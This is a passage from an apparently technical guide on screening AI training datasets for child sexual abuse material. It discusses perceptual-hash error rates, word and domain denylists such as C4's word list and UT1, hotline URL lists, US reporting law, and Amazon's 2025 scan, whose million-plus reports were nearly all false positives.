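| Steinebach, similar photographs | 2 million | None | None | Too few to measure |
| Steinebach, varied photographs | 96 million | None | None | Too few to measure |
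| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, stricter threshold | 20.5 billion | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20.5 billion |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, looser threshold | 20.5 billion | 32 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 640 million |

*The rows for Steinebach use his compromise settings. The numbers of comparisons and the rates per comparison follow from the sizes of the collections.*

Faces are probably close to a worst case for false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches in a collection of photographs without people. The celebrity pictures are mostly frontal portraits, which resemble each other more than the pictures in a web crawl do. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they asked organisations with access to abuse material for help with a more realistic test but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Abuse images show people, as do many of the pictures in a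 training dataset, so the false-match rate for a web dataset probably lies between their results for faces and for pictures without people.

If every file in a dataset of five billion were a portrait of this kind, matching the dataset against a list of three million hashes would produce about 730,000 false positives at the stricter threshold and about 23 million at the looser one. Real datasets should produce fewer, but nobody has published a measurement of how many fewer.

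The paper's figures for missed matches need more caution. PhotoDNA missed 24% of the pairs that should have matched at the stricter threshold and 18% at the looser one. The researchers counted very close poses as pairs that should match, as well as copies of one photograph, so these figures don't necessarily contradict Steinebach's 99%. His test more directly measures how well copies are found, which is the purpose of a hash list, although he too made the copies himself.

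### The figure of 1 in 50 billion

Officials often quote a much lower error rate. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) write that they know of large-scale private tests in which PhotoDNA had a false-positive rate of around 1 in 50 billion and found more than 99% of true matches, provided nobody was trying to defeat it, but they do not describe the tests. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was a technical director at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

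Farid, who had helped to develop PhotoDNA, had already given the US Congress an "expected error rate" of approximately 1 in 50 billion in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), but he gave no method. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel name a 2019 report by Farid as the origin of the estimate. They separately quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for any technology that would detect abuse images. It had to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of the images it should. Both numbers that Levy and Robinson attribute to private testing are therefore the same as the design targets. Without access to the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests confirmed the targets or somebody passed on the targets as results.

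Neither Farid nor Levy and Robinson say whether the false positive rate is per file or per comparison. Scanning five billion files against a list of three million hashes would probably produce no false positives if the rate is per file, but about 300,000 if it is per comparison. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying an image, which suggests a rate per file but is not conclusive.

How badly PhotoDNA did in the test on faces also depends on whether the target error rate is per file or per comparison. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that its error rate is many orders of magnitude above the target. That is correct if the target is per file, since one photograph in 100,000 had a false match even at the stricter threshold. If the target is per comparison, the error rate at that threshold is only about two and a half times too high, and that figure comes from a single falsely matched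 pair. A function that exactly met the target, with a true rate of 1 in 50 billion, would produce at least one false match in a test of this size about a third of the time. At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA missed the target both per file and per comparison.

As a rule of thumb, to show that a false-match rate is below 1 in 50 billion, a tester needs about 150 billion trials without a false match. If the figure is per comparison, such a test would be large but possible. Comparing some 550,000 varied photographs with one another would provide enough comparisons, although they would not be fully independent because each photograph appears in many of them. If the figure is per file, the tester would need 150 billion harmless files, far more than any public test could use. Until somebody publishes the method and the unit, builders cannot rely on the figure to predict how many false positives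 a scan will produce.

### Precision in a web-sized dataset

As explained earlier, precision depends on prevalence *p*, recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, which has to be the rate per file:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Take an invented dataset of five billion files in which one file in a million is CSAM, and a tool with a recall of 90%. There are 5,000 abuse images, and the tool finds 4,500 of them. Everything else depends on *f*:

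| False-positive rate per file | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 5 | 99.9% |

If a tool wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000, more than 99 of every 100 files it flags here would be harmless. To reach 90% precision with a list of three million hashes, its false-match rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 30 trillion. The largest public test of PhotoDNA made 20.5 billion comparisons, far too few to prove a rate that low even if it had found no false matches.

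The precision in this example depends heavily on how common CSAM is in the dataset, which nobody knows before a scan. If one file in 10,000 were CSAM, the tool with the worst false-positive rate would find 450,000 abuse images along with its 500,000 false hits, for a precision of 47%. Precision measured on a social network or a police seizure is therefore a poor guide to precision on a web crawl, even with the same software and settings.

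### Choosing a threshold for training data

Levy and Robinson report that online platforms set near matching for very high precision, because people have to review the matches and each false one intrudes on a user's privacy. Dataset builders can tolerate more false matches if they only delete the files. The 500,000 false matches in the worst case above are only 0.01% of the dataset, and a builder could delete them all without noticing any effect on the model. But the builder could not sensibly send all 504,500 matches to a hotline as suspected child abuse material when only 4,500 of them show abuse.

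It therefore makes sense to use a looser threshold for leaving files out than for treating them as probable CSAM. The builder can run the search once at the looser setting and store the distance with each match, so that the closest matches can go to reviewers first. The builder must still handle the other matches lawfully, and should take legal advice about them before the scan begins. The looser setting may also skew the dataset. If false matches are concentrated among portraits, as the test on faces suggests, the scan will remove pictures of people more often than pictures of landscapes, and the total number of matches won't show this.

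If the list keeper agrees, builders can estimate their own false-positive rate by scanning a large collection of photographs against the real list at the planned threshold. If the photographs come from a source they have good reason to trust, such as a museum or a mapping agency, nearly all the matches should be false. Dividing the number of matches by the number of files scanned gives a rate for the list they will use, and the unit is clearly per file. The collection needs to include plenty of photographs of people, or the estimate will be too low.

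If a million trusted photographs produce no match, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, or 15,000 false hits in five billion files. With 4,500 true hits, precision could be as low as 23%. A builder should plan for that many false hits even if the trial produces none.

Any perceptual hash will produce some false positives. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compares detection tools with airport scanners and speed cameras, which also make mistakes, and argues for procedures that protect innocent people from the consequences. That is reasonable, but the procedures must be able to handle the number of mistakes, and for web-sized datasets the published tests leave that number uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

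## Blocking by web address and by word

Denylists take much less computation to apply than perceptual hashes, because the program checks only an address or some text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model trained mainly on Common Crawl, lists the processing time for each cleaning step. Filtering by address took 1.68% of the total, while picking out the English pages took 14.3%.

Dataset builders use denylists mainly to remove pornography, spam and malware. The two best-known public lists come from a stock-photo company's search box and a French university's web filter, and neither has a section for CSAM. Hotlines keep lists of addresses where they have seen CSAM, but share them only under licence.

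### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web text that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They removed every page that contained any word from a public list of offensive words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made with every filter except the word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (roughly, words), or 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

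The filter removes a page if even one of its words is on the list. Suppose each word has a chance *q* of being listed. The filter then removes a page of *n* words with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in 10,000, it removes 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages. On real pages, offensive words cluster by subject, but a one-word rule will always remove long documents more often than short ones.

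Captions are short, so a word list is less likely to remove one by mistake. With the same *q*, it would remove only 0.1% of ten-word captions. LAION's original filter for illegal images relied partly on keywords. But a caption may be only a file name, which leaves almost no words to check against the list.

Dodge's team took a random sample of 100,000 pages removed from C4 and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

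The losses also fell unevenly on different writers. The team used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate the dialect of each page:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, and the comparison does not separate pornographic pages from the rest, so part of the gap could come from misclassified dialects or from pornography that the list was right to remove. The number of pages is also small. African American English made up 0.07% of C4 after filtering, which implies that the list removed about 185,000 such pages out of 30 million. But the filter further reduced the share of dialects that were already scarce in the dataset.

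The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most pages in this small sample were therefore offensive or sexual, but the filter also removed legislative debates about same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all, partly because people can write hateful or lewd things without using any of the listed words.

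The list's origin explains many of the mistakes. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) says the stock-photo company used it to keep words out of search suggestions and recommendations. The test for an entry was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", which the article acknowledges is subjective. Leaving a medical term out of search suggestions does no harm, but C4's builders discarded any page that contained a listed word.

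Anyone can propose a change to the list, but the maintainers accepted only 18 of the 99 proposals recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *LDNOOBW / List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats*. They took almost two years on average to close a proposal, and accepted none in the latest year counted.

### The Toulouse domain list

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) cites Dodge's audit as a reason to judge pages by address instead of content. Penedo's team started from a list, usually called UT1, of about 4.6 million domains from Université Toulouse Capitole.

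Schools and universities use the UT1 list to control what students can open. People and automated programs add entries, and the programs look through search engines, existing indexes and sites already on the list, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Fabrice Prigent, who maintains the list, updates it two or three times a week. Its adult category had about 3.7 million entries at the time of the paper and 4.64 million by October 2024.

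The process for correcting an entry is informal. Prigent asks users to report mistakes by email. The French education ministry, which called the Toulouse lists a national reference in 2011, also pointed to an online form for adding or removing addresses.

Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists* lists UT1's more than 60 categories and their sizes. None is for CSAM. The "child" category contains 75 websites suitable for children under ten, so a builder who chose categories by name alone could block these sites while trying to block CSAM. Other categories contain banks, newspapers and cooking sites, and one contains 20 sex-education sites that filters can mistake for pornography.

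RefinedWeb's team chose ten categories, including pornography, gambling, phishing and file hosting, and tried them on 832 million pages. The list matched 6.04 million of these, or 0.73%. Some domains matched only one page and others as many as 79,000, so the team inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches. They removed harmless ones, such as blogging platforms and popular-culture news sites, from their copy of the list. Fewer than 100 of the 4.6 million domains were listed wrongly, yet they accounted for a significant part of the text the list removed. The error rate per domain is therefore a poor guide to how much text a builder loses by mistake. Checking the domains with the most matches takes a few hours and catches the errors that remove the most text, but it leaves errors on smaller sites in place.

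The team could make this check because UT1 is public. In 2010 Jean Glavany, a French member of parliament, asked the government whether a commercial filter for schools blocked a family-planning site, information about abortion and the websites of gay organisations. The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 96992* records his complaint that the filter's criteria were unknown and its list was secret. The ministry replied that it recommended no particular software and that head teachers set their school's filtering policy.

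RefinedWeb also checks the address itself for words from three lists. A word from the most severe list counts even inside a longer string. A word from the middle list must stand alone, and the mildest words count only if at least two appear together. Penedo and colleagues kept short, ambiguous words off the most severe list because such words also occur inside harmless names. Requiring two mild words protects medical and legal pages whose addresses contain a single suggestive word.

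Word lists need the same care in other languages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish dataset whose builders checked a class of pages their quality classifier had rejected. Most were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles. Flagged words on these pages were mostly false alarms, such as a gambling term inside the Turkish word for concrete.

### Denylists in later open datasets

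Later builders have mostly adopted RefinedWeb's approach. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used part of the RefinedWeb setup, including an address list for adult content, on 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the work to other languages, and its builders applied the adult list before sorting pages by language, so one list had to cover every language. *Olmo 3* reuses the lists from both FineWeb and RefinedWeb. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German language model for phones, describes using UT1 to block adult sites, advertising, malware and fake news. *FLUX* (2026) combines UT1 with three lists of address words like RefinedWeb's.

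| Dataset | Denylist | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Words in page text | 7.6% of pages, 21% of tokens |
| RefinedWeb, trial on 832 million pages | UT1, before corrections | 0.73% of pages |
| Olmo 3 | FineWeb and RefinedWeb lists | 0.9% of pages |
| FLUX, part of a 2025 snapshot | UT1 | 0.26% of tokens |
| FLUX, same data | Three lists of address words | 0.08% of tokens |

*The C4 shares follow from the audit's totals. The last row adds up the three lists.*

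Address lists removed under 1% in each of these cases, and the word list on page text removed far more. The rows count different things, so small differences between them mean little. None of the figures shows how much CSAM a list removed, because the counts include whole pages with any kind of unwanted content. Builders also block addresses for other reasons, as when RefinedWeb's team blocked Wikipedia and several other respected sources to avoid duplicates if somebody later combined RefinedWeb with them.

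A low share can mean that a crawl contained few adult pages or that the list missed most of them, and there is reason to suspect the second for some languages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimates, from one snapshot per year, that adult content made up 56% of Common Crawl's Chinese text in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. The audit also found traces of this spam in widely used open Chinese datasets, so their filters let some of it through. This is adult text rather than CSAM, and swings this large may partly reflect which sites Common Crawl happened to visit. Still, a list that removes 1% of a mostly English crawl could be nearly useless for another language.

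A builder who copies RefinedWeb's version of UT1 keeps its corrections but misses every site added after 2023. Downloading the current UT1 list brings in the newest entries, but also restores the harmless domains that RefinedWeb's team removed, unless Prigent has since removed them too. The sensible course is to download the current list and repeat the check of its most frequent matches.

### How denylists go out of date

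Word lists become outdated as people change the words they use. The Chinese audit found that the vocabulary of spam and adult pages shifted from one snapshot to the next, so a fixed list would catch less each year. It would still wrongly block the same kinds of harmless pages, because the ordinary meanings of its words change much more slowly.

Domain lists become outdated as sites close or change hands. According to IPFire's *Violence*, a list that combines three public sources, 39% of the 266 domains in UT1's violence category are dead, and one is a known false positive. The share of dead domains could be quite different among UT1's millions of adult domains.

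Listing a dead domain can help a dataset builder, though not a school filter, because the site may have been active when Common Crawl visited it. *Apertus* (2025) shows how to apply a current list to old crawls. To respect website owners' wishes, its team identified sites that now block AI crawlers and removed their pages from every snapshot since 2013. The same method would work equally well with a list of harmful sites, but it would also delete harmless pages if a domain had a different owner when Common Crawl copied them.

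Entire lists can vanish as well. Tremer (2025) writes in *Let's launch our own blocklists* that after a list called Shalla closed, the free firewall IPFire had only one good public list of domains by category left, the one from Toulouse. Chris W reports in *Shalla block list is offline but still available in pfBlocker* that another firewall still offered Shalla more than a year after it went offline, although every attempt to download it failed. Such failures are easy to overlook. When one of Tremer's colleagues entered a list's address in the wrong format, the settings page finished normally and only the system log recorded an error. A dataset builder should check that each denylist loaded and that it removed a plausible number of pages.

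### Restricted lists of addresses

Université Toulouse Capitole can publish UT1 because most of the sites on it are legal and anybody could find them with a search engine. A hotline cannot publish a list such as IWF's *URL List*, because every entry is a web page, image link or website where an analyst has confirmed CSAM, and readers could use the list to find abuse images that were still online. A more accurate and up-to-date list would help offenders more. For the same reason, a builder who uses such a list can publish the number of items removed but must keep the addresses secret.

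IWF also keeps track of where the list is in use. IWF's *URL List Global Deployment Audit* (2025) requires licensees to declare the countries.

Secrecy makes a formal appeals process more important because outsiders cannot check the list for mistakes. IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* allows publishers, hosting companies, victims and internet users to appeal if they think IWF has blocked something legal. IWF first reassesses the content. If it still considers the material potentially criminal, the case can go to the police and then to an independent inspector. When an appeal succeeds, IWF removes the address and tells licensees to update their copies.

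IWF's appeals process was once weaker. Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation* quotes Mike Godwin, then chief lawyer of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. He said that when Wikimedia protested against a block, IWF replied that it had already held an appeal on Wikimedia's behalf and that Wikimedia had lost. IWF later revised the process. But a website owner can appeal only after noticing the block, and nobody outside a project is likely to notice that a page is missing from a training dataset.

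Restricted lists go out of date within days. Each address spent an average of about 10 days on the list in 2025 (the total time for all entries divided by the number of different addresses), compared with about 17 in IWF's figures for 2024. IWF asks members to refresh their copies at least once every 24 hours.

IWF drops addresses from its list once the images are no longer online, which matters more for a dataset than for an internet provider. If a builder downloads images in June and checks their addresses in December, IWF will have dropped most of June's entries, and the check will miss nearly all of the listed images the builder still has. The builder needs to use the list on the day of the download, or ask whether IWF can check the addresses against its records for that date.

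### Blocking a page or a whole domain

IWF labels each entry as a single address or an entire domain, and asks members to block at the level shown. It lists a whole domain only if the site is dedicated to child sexual abuse. According to Open Rights Group, several British internet providers once blocked the entire Internet Archive, a huge library of old web pages, after IWF had listed one or more addresses within it. The providers' filters had applied IWF's narrow entries too broadly.

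Blocking only the listed pages loses almost no harmless text, but leaves any abuse images on the same site that no analyst has seen. Here is an invented example with two sites, whose pages contain 500 words each:

| | Photo-sharing platform | Small forum |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the dataset | 200,000 | 50 |
| Pages with abuse images | 20 | 40 |
| Abuse pages on the hotline's list | 4 | 10 |
| Abuse pages removed by blocking listed pages | 4 | 10 |
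| Abuse pages removed by blocking the domain | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless words lost by blocking the domain | About 100 million | 5,000 |

Blocking the forum's domain removes 30 more abuse pages, along with 10 harmless ones. Blocking the platform's domain removes 16 more abuse pages and 199,980 harmless ones, or about 12,500 harmless pages for each extra abuse page. If a site has *N* pages in the dataset, *B* of them with abuse images and *L* of those on the list, blocking its domain removes (*N* − *B*) / (*B* − *L*) harmless pages for each extra abuse page.

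A builder knows *N* and *L* but not *B*. The best available clue is the share of the site's pages on the list, which is 20% for the forum and 0.002% for the platform. A high share is a good reason to drop the whole site.

Dropping the whole platform would barely shrink a large dataset. Its 100 million words are less than a thousandth of a percent of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The greater danger, as C4's losses suggest, is that dropping it could remove much of what one community or the speakers of a small language have written online. A builder who wants to drop a whole domain because a few of its pages are listed should ask the hotline first, since IWF tells members not to block more than the entry covers.

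Blocking single pages works only if the builder has the right address to compare. A hotline may list the page where an image appears, while a dataset such as LAION-5B records only the address of the image file, often on another domain, so the two will never match. Addresses for the same page can also differ slightly. RefinedWeb's team found many duplicate pages whose addresses differed only in the extra parameters at the end. Builders who plan to use a hotline's list should therefore keep both the page and image addresses when they extract image-text pairs from the crawl, and put both into a standard form before comparing them.

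## What to do with a match: review, removal and reporting

A scan gives the builder a list of flagged files. Some may be illegal to possess, and in a web-sized dataset most may be harmless. Before the scan starts, the builder should decide who will handle the list, because an employee who opens a file to check it may be committing an offence.

### The steps after a hit

The software should first move the flagged file out of the dataset and into encrypted storage that only named people can open. If nobody on the project may lawfully hold such files, the software can hash each download while it is still in memory and write it to disk only if nothing matches. A flagged file can also survive in the thumbnails, caches and backups that data pipelines make.

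Next, the builder must decide who may look at the matches. A large company may have trained reviewers and lawyers who have approved their work. Most other projects have to rely on a hotline or do without review. They can still rank their matches without viewing them, from exact matches down to perceptual matches that barely meet the threshold.

The builder can remove a match without waiting for review. The builder should delete the whole row, including the link, because readers of a published dataset could use the link to find the image. The builder should also look for copies of the image at other links and in any smaller datasets drawn from the same pool.

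A report about a scraped image is most useful if it gives the addresses of the file and the page it appeared on, the download date, the file name and the hash. It should also name the list that matched and make clear whether a person has confirmed the match. The crawler has to save the addresses and date when it downloads the image, because nobody can reliably work them out from the image later.

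A company that removes a file from the dataset and reports it under American law has to keep what it reported for a year, in secure storage away from the training data.

### The American reporting duty

The duty to report is in section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code. Much of its current wording comes from the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*. It applies to "providers", which are electronic communication services (which let people send and receive messages) and remote computing services (which offer the public storage or processing). A provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent child pornography offence must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The law does not require providers to scan for such material.

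Neither the duty nor the definition mentions training data. The duty depends on what the provider knows, not where the file was found, so it seems to cover a cloud company that finds abuse images in a web crawl. A site that hosts other people's datasets is probably also a provider, but a university group that only downloads and filters a crawl probably is not.

It is less clear when a match amounts to actual knowledge. An exact match with a well-reviewed entry comes close. If only one flagged file in several hundred is CSAM, it is hard to argue that the builder knows a particular file is CSAM before somebody has looked at it. A company's lawyers may still prefer to report everything, because Section 2258A sets fines for knowingly failing to report but none for reporting a harmless picture. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024)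 raised the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000.

The law also requires a report to include only the provider's contact details. Everything else, including the web address, the location and the file, is at the provider's "sole discretion". Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted NCMEC's own complaint about this in a March letter asking its president which companies reported badly (Grassley, 2026). NCMEC, however, must make every report available to law enforcement, however little it contains.

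After a provider submits a report, it must preserve the report's contents for a year. The REPORT Act extended this period from 90 days and lets providers keep the material longer to help prevent child exploitation. Providers must follow the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that could give context, which for a scraped image would sensibly include the crawl record showing its source. They may disclose reported material only to NCMEC and law enforcement, or to answer legal process, so a company cannot send its matches to an outside researcher to check.

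### Researchers and small developers

A researcher who is not a provider has no duty to report under section 2258A, but also gets none of its protection. The preservation rule does not allow the researcher to keep abuse images for a year.

Congress has drawn the exceptions narrowly. The REPORT Act protects vendors that NCMEC hires, provided they limit staff access, use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, and pass an independent security audit every year. It also protects people who report images of their own abuse as children, and their representatives. A graduate student who finds a match in a downloaded dataset is in neither group.

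Companies that test whether their image generators can produce abuse material also risk prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal for a safe harbour that would protect them. The proposal covers model testing, so a dataset builder would need a separate exemption.

A small team should therefore avoid holding the files. With a link dataset, it can compare stored hashes or addresses and report the suspect addresses without downloading anything. Anyone can use the CyberTipline, which received 170,193 reports from the public in 2025, according to NCMEC. If the files are already on the team's disks, deleting them may destroy evidence, but keeping them may be a crime. The team should stop the pipeline, cut off access, and ask a lawyer and the national hotline what to do, without opening or copying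 anything. This is much easier to arrange in advance. The Stanford researchers who examined LAION-5B, for example, had partners who could lawfully confirm their matches.

### Amazon's 2025 scan

During 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web for known CSAM before using them to train its AI models. Its annual account of its work against child abuse gives the number scanned only as "billions". The software flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed all of them and reported them to NCMEC, through an account called Amazon AI Services, before anyone had looked at them.

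Amazon's scan compared hashes with a database of known abuse material. It used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg investigation that first explained the reports in January. The spokesperson acknowledged that the threshold produced a high percentage of false positives but gave no number.

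In an April letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that its staff had since reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items as CSAM. The other 1,093,671 were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Precision was therefore 0.4%.

The false-positive rate depends on how many items Amazon scanned, which it has not published. "Billions" most likely means somewhere between two and ten billion, although it could be more:

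| If Amazon scanned | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Items confirmed as CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 457,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2.3 million |

*Calculated from Amazon's published counts.*

At every size in the table, the software correctly cleared more than 99.9% of harmless items, but precision was still 0.4% because there was so little known CSAM to find. The last column gives a minimum for prevalence, since it leaves out new material and any known material that the scan missed.

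The threshold may not have been especially loose. Amazon has not named its hash function or its list, but if the list had three million entries, the rates in the table would mean one false match per 5.5 to 27 billion comparisons. PhotoDNA produced one per 20.5 billion in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test on portraits, at the stricter of their two thresholds.

Amazon reviewed its own reports and has not published the standard its reviewers used or how often they disagreed. Reviewers who were unsure of a teenager's age may have counted the image as a false positive, as the Dutch police reviewers in the study by Rottier and colleagues tended to do. That could change the figure of 4,376, but it could hardly account for a million files. The review also covered only flagged items, so it cannot show how much abuse material went unflagged.

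Amazon's photo storage service, Amazon Photos, uses Thorn's Safer to match uploads and already had people verify the matches before reporting them. According to Amazon, the service reported 21,437 images in 2025. The whole company filed 1,120,171 reports that year, of which 26,500 remained after the retraction. The unreviewed scan of training data had produced 98% of the original total.

### Reports that nobody could use

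NCMEC told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, because they did not identify a suspect or a location. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, which summarises NCMEC's letter, quotes an Amazon representative as telling NCMEC that the company deliberately designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user.

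A scraped image has no user account attached, so a dataset builder can seldom name a suspect. But a match with known material usually means that somebody has put an old abuse image back online, and if NCMEC knows the address, it can ask the website's host to take the image down. NCMEC says it sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and that the average image or video came down in 2.6 days. It had no address for any of the 4,376 files that Amazon later confirmed, so it could not send notices for them. Some of those files may have stayed online for more than a year after Amazon's software found them.

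In January, Amazon said it did not have the necessary data because of how it sourced the material. By April, it had identified addresses for confirmed files "where available" and given them to NCMEC. At least some of the sources could therefore be recovered, but Amazon has not explained how it recovered them or why it could not do so earlier.

NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who studies how companies report abuse material, that the reports also contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC's staff therefore could not tell that almost all of the reports were wrong. They learned about the false positives only in the week before Bloomberg published its investigation.

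### The "Generative AI" box

Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form. According to the form's technical documentation, this label means that a file's content is believed to be AI-generated, but some companies also tick it when a user asks a chatbot for abuse material, when a user uploads a real abuse image to an AI tool, or when they find such an image in training data. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC had known about these different uses since at least February 2025.

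In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent about 380,000 of those reports, none of which concerned AI-generated material. The newspaper published a correction the next day, saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. Techdirt points out that the correction still did not mention the main source of the reports, the screening of training data. The misreading lasted six months, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated it.

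NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole year in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or engaging with a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to classify it | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to create CSAM | More than 30,000 |
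| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | More than 3,000 |

These totals are still unstable. Another version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives the number of unclassifiable reports as more than 200,000, which fits NCMEC's overall total of 1.5 million better. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gave a total close to what remains after subtracting Amazon's reports. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking NCMEC to define a report with a "generative AI nexus" and to provide separate counts for chatbots and for images (Ossoff, 2026).

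Some of the first corrections also went out of date. On 29 January, Pfefferkorn wrote that all of Amazon's reports had flagged known CSAM, and Techdirt described them the same way. That was a reasonable reading of Amazon's statement that its tool matched files against known material, but a hash match is only evidence that a file is on the list. The April figures show that about one report in 250 was right, so citing the January accounts as proof that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of known abuse images repeats a second misreading.

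NCMEC's later breakdown does not support Pfefferkorn's further conclusion that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very rare. It lists more than 182,000 reports of users possessing, creating or trying to create such material, or using AI on existing abuse files. The July coverage exaggerated the number of reports about AI-generated images, and the January commentary understated it.

### Who should have prevented the confusion

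Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC. She argues that NCMEC controls the form and should have replaced the single box with more specific choices, since it knew companies used the box in different ways. She also asks why NCMEC did not find out what was happening when Amazon AI Services went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. The two organisations already knew each other, as Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

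She complains that Amazon knowingly sent hundreds of thousands of reports that were useless or even wrong. She drafts a two-sentence explanation that Amazon could have given at the start, saying that the reports came from scanning training data at a cautious threshold, that many were probably false positives, and that none was known to involve AI-generated material.

NCMEC replied that it had begun to modernise its reporting system, which will take several years, and that even a better form depends on what companies choose to enter. Both points are fair. More checkboxes would have shown the public that Amazon's reports concerned training data, but could not have supplied the missing addresses or revealed the false positives. According to Pfefferkorn, the form also had no specific field for a perceptual hash or a match identifier, so even a careful dataset builder would have had to put the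 most relevant technical details elsewhere.

Amazon defended its caution in a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It said it had told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports, that they would not contain enough information to act on. It said the channel was meant to keep them from diluting its other reports. The separate channel did help, because NCMEC could later subtract these reports from its totals. But NCMEC said the 2024 warning did not cover false positives.

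The defence is a convincing reason to remove the files but not to report every match, because Amazon had the staff to check them and eventually did.

### What changed by August 2026

In April 2026 Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon, that had together sent 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, and in August NCMEC wrote to him about the results. Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file, its name, its source address and other context, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon has also added filters that it says substantially reduce the false-positive rate. It has not published the new rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better matching and how much from reviewers discarding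 false matches.

The committee credits the inquiry for these changes, but some may have started earlier, since NCMEC noticed significant improvements from Amazon in the first months of 2026, after the Bloomberg investigation. The changes address NCMEC's main complaints. They also require Amazon to keep and protect the confirmed files, because a provider must preserve whatever it puts in a report.

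### Removing on a loose match, reporting after review

A builder can remove files on a loose match but should report them only after review, as Amazon's figures illustrate. If Amazon scanned at least two billion items, removing all 1.1 million matches took out no more than 0.055% of the data. Reporting them all gave NCMEC 250 mistaken reports for each correct one, which made the correct ones hard to find.

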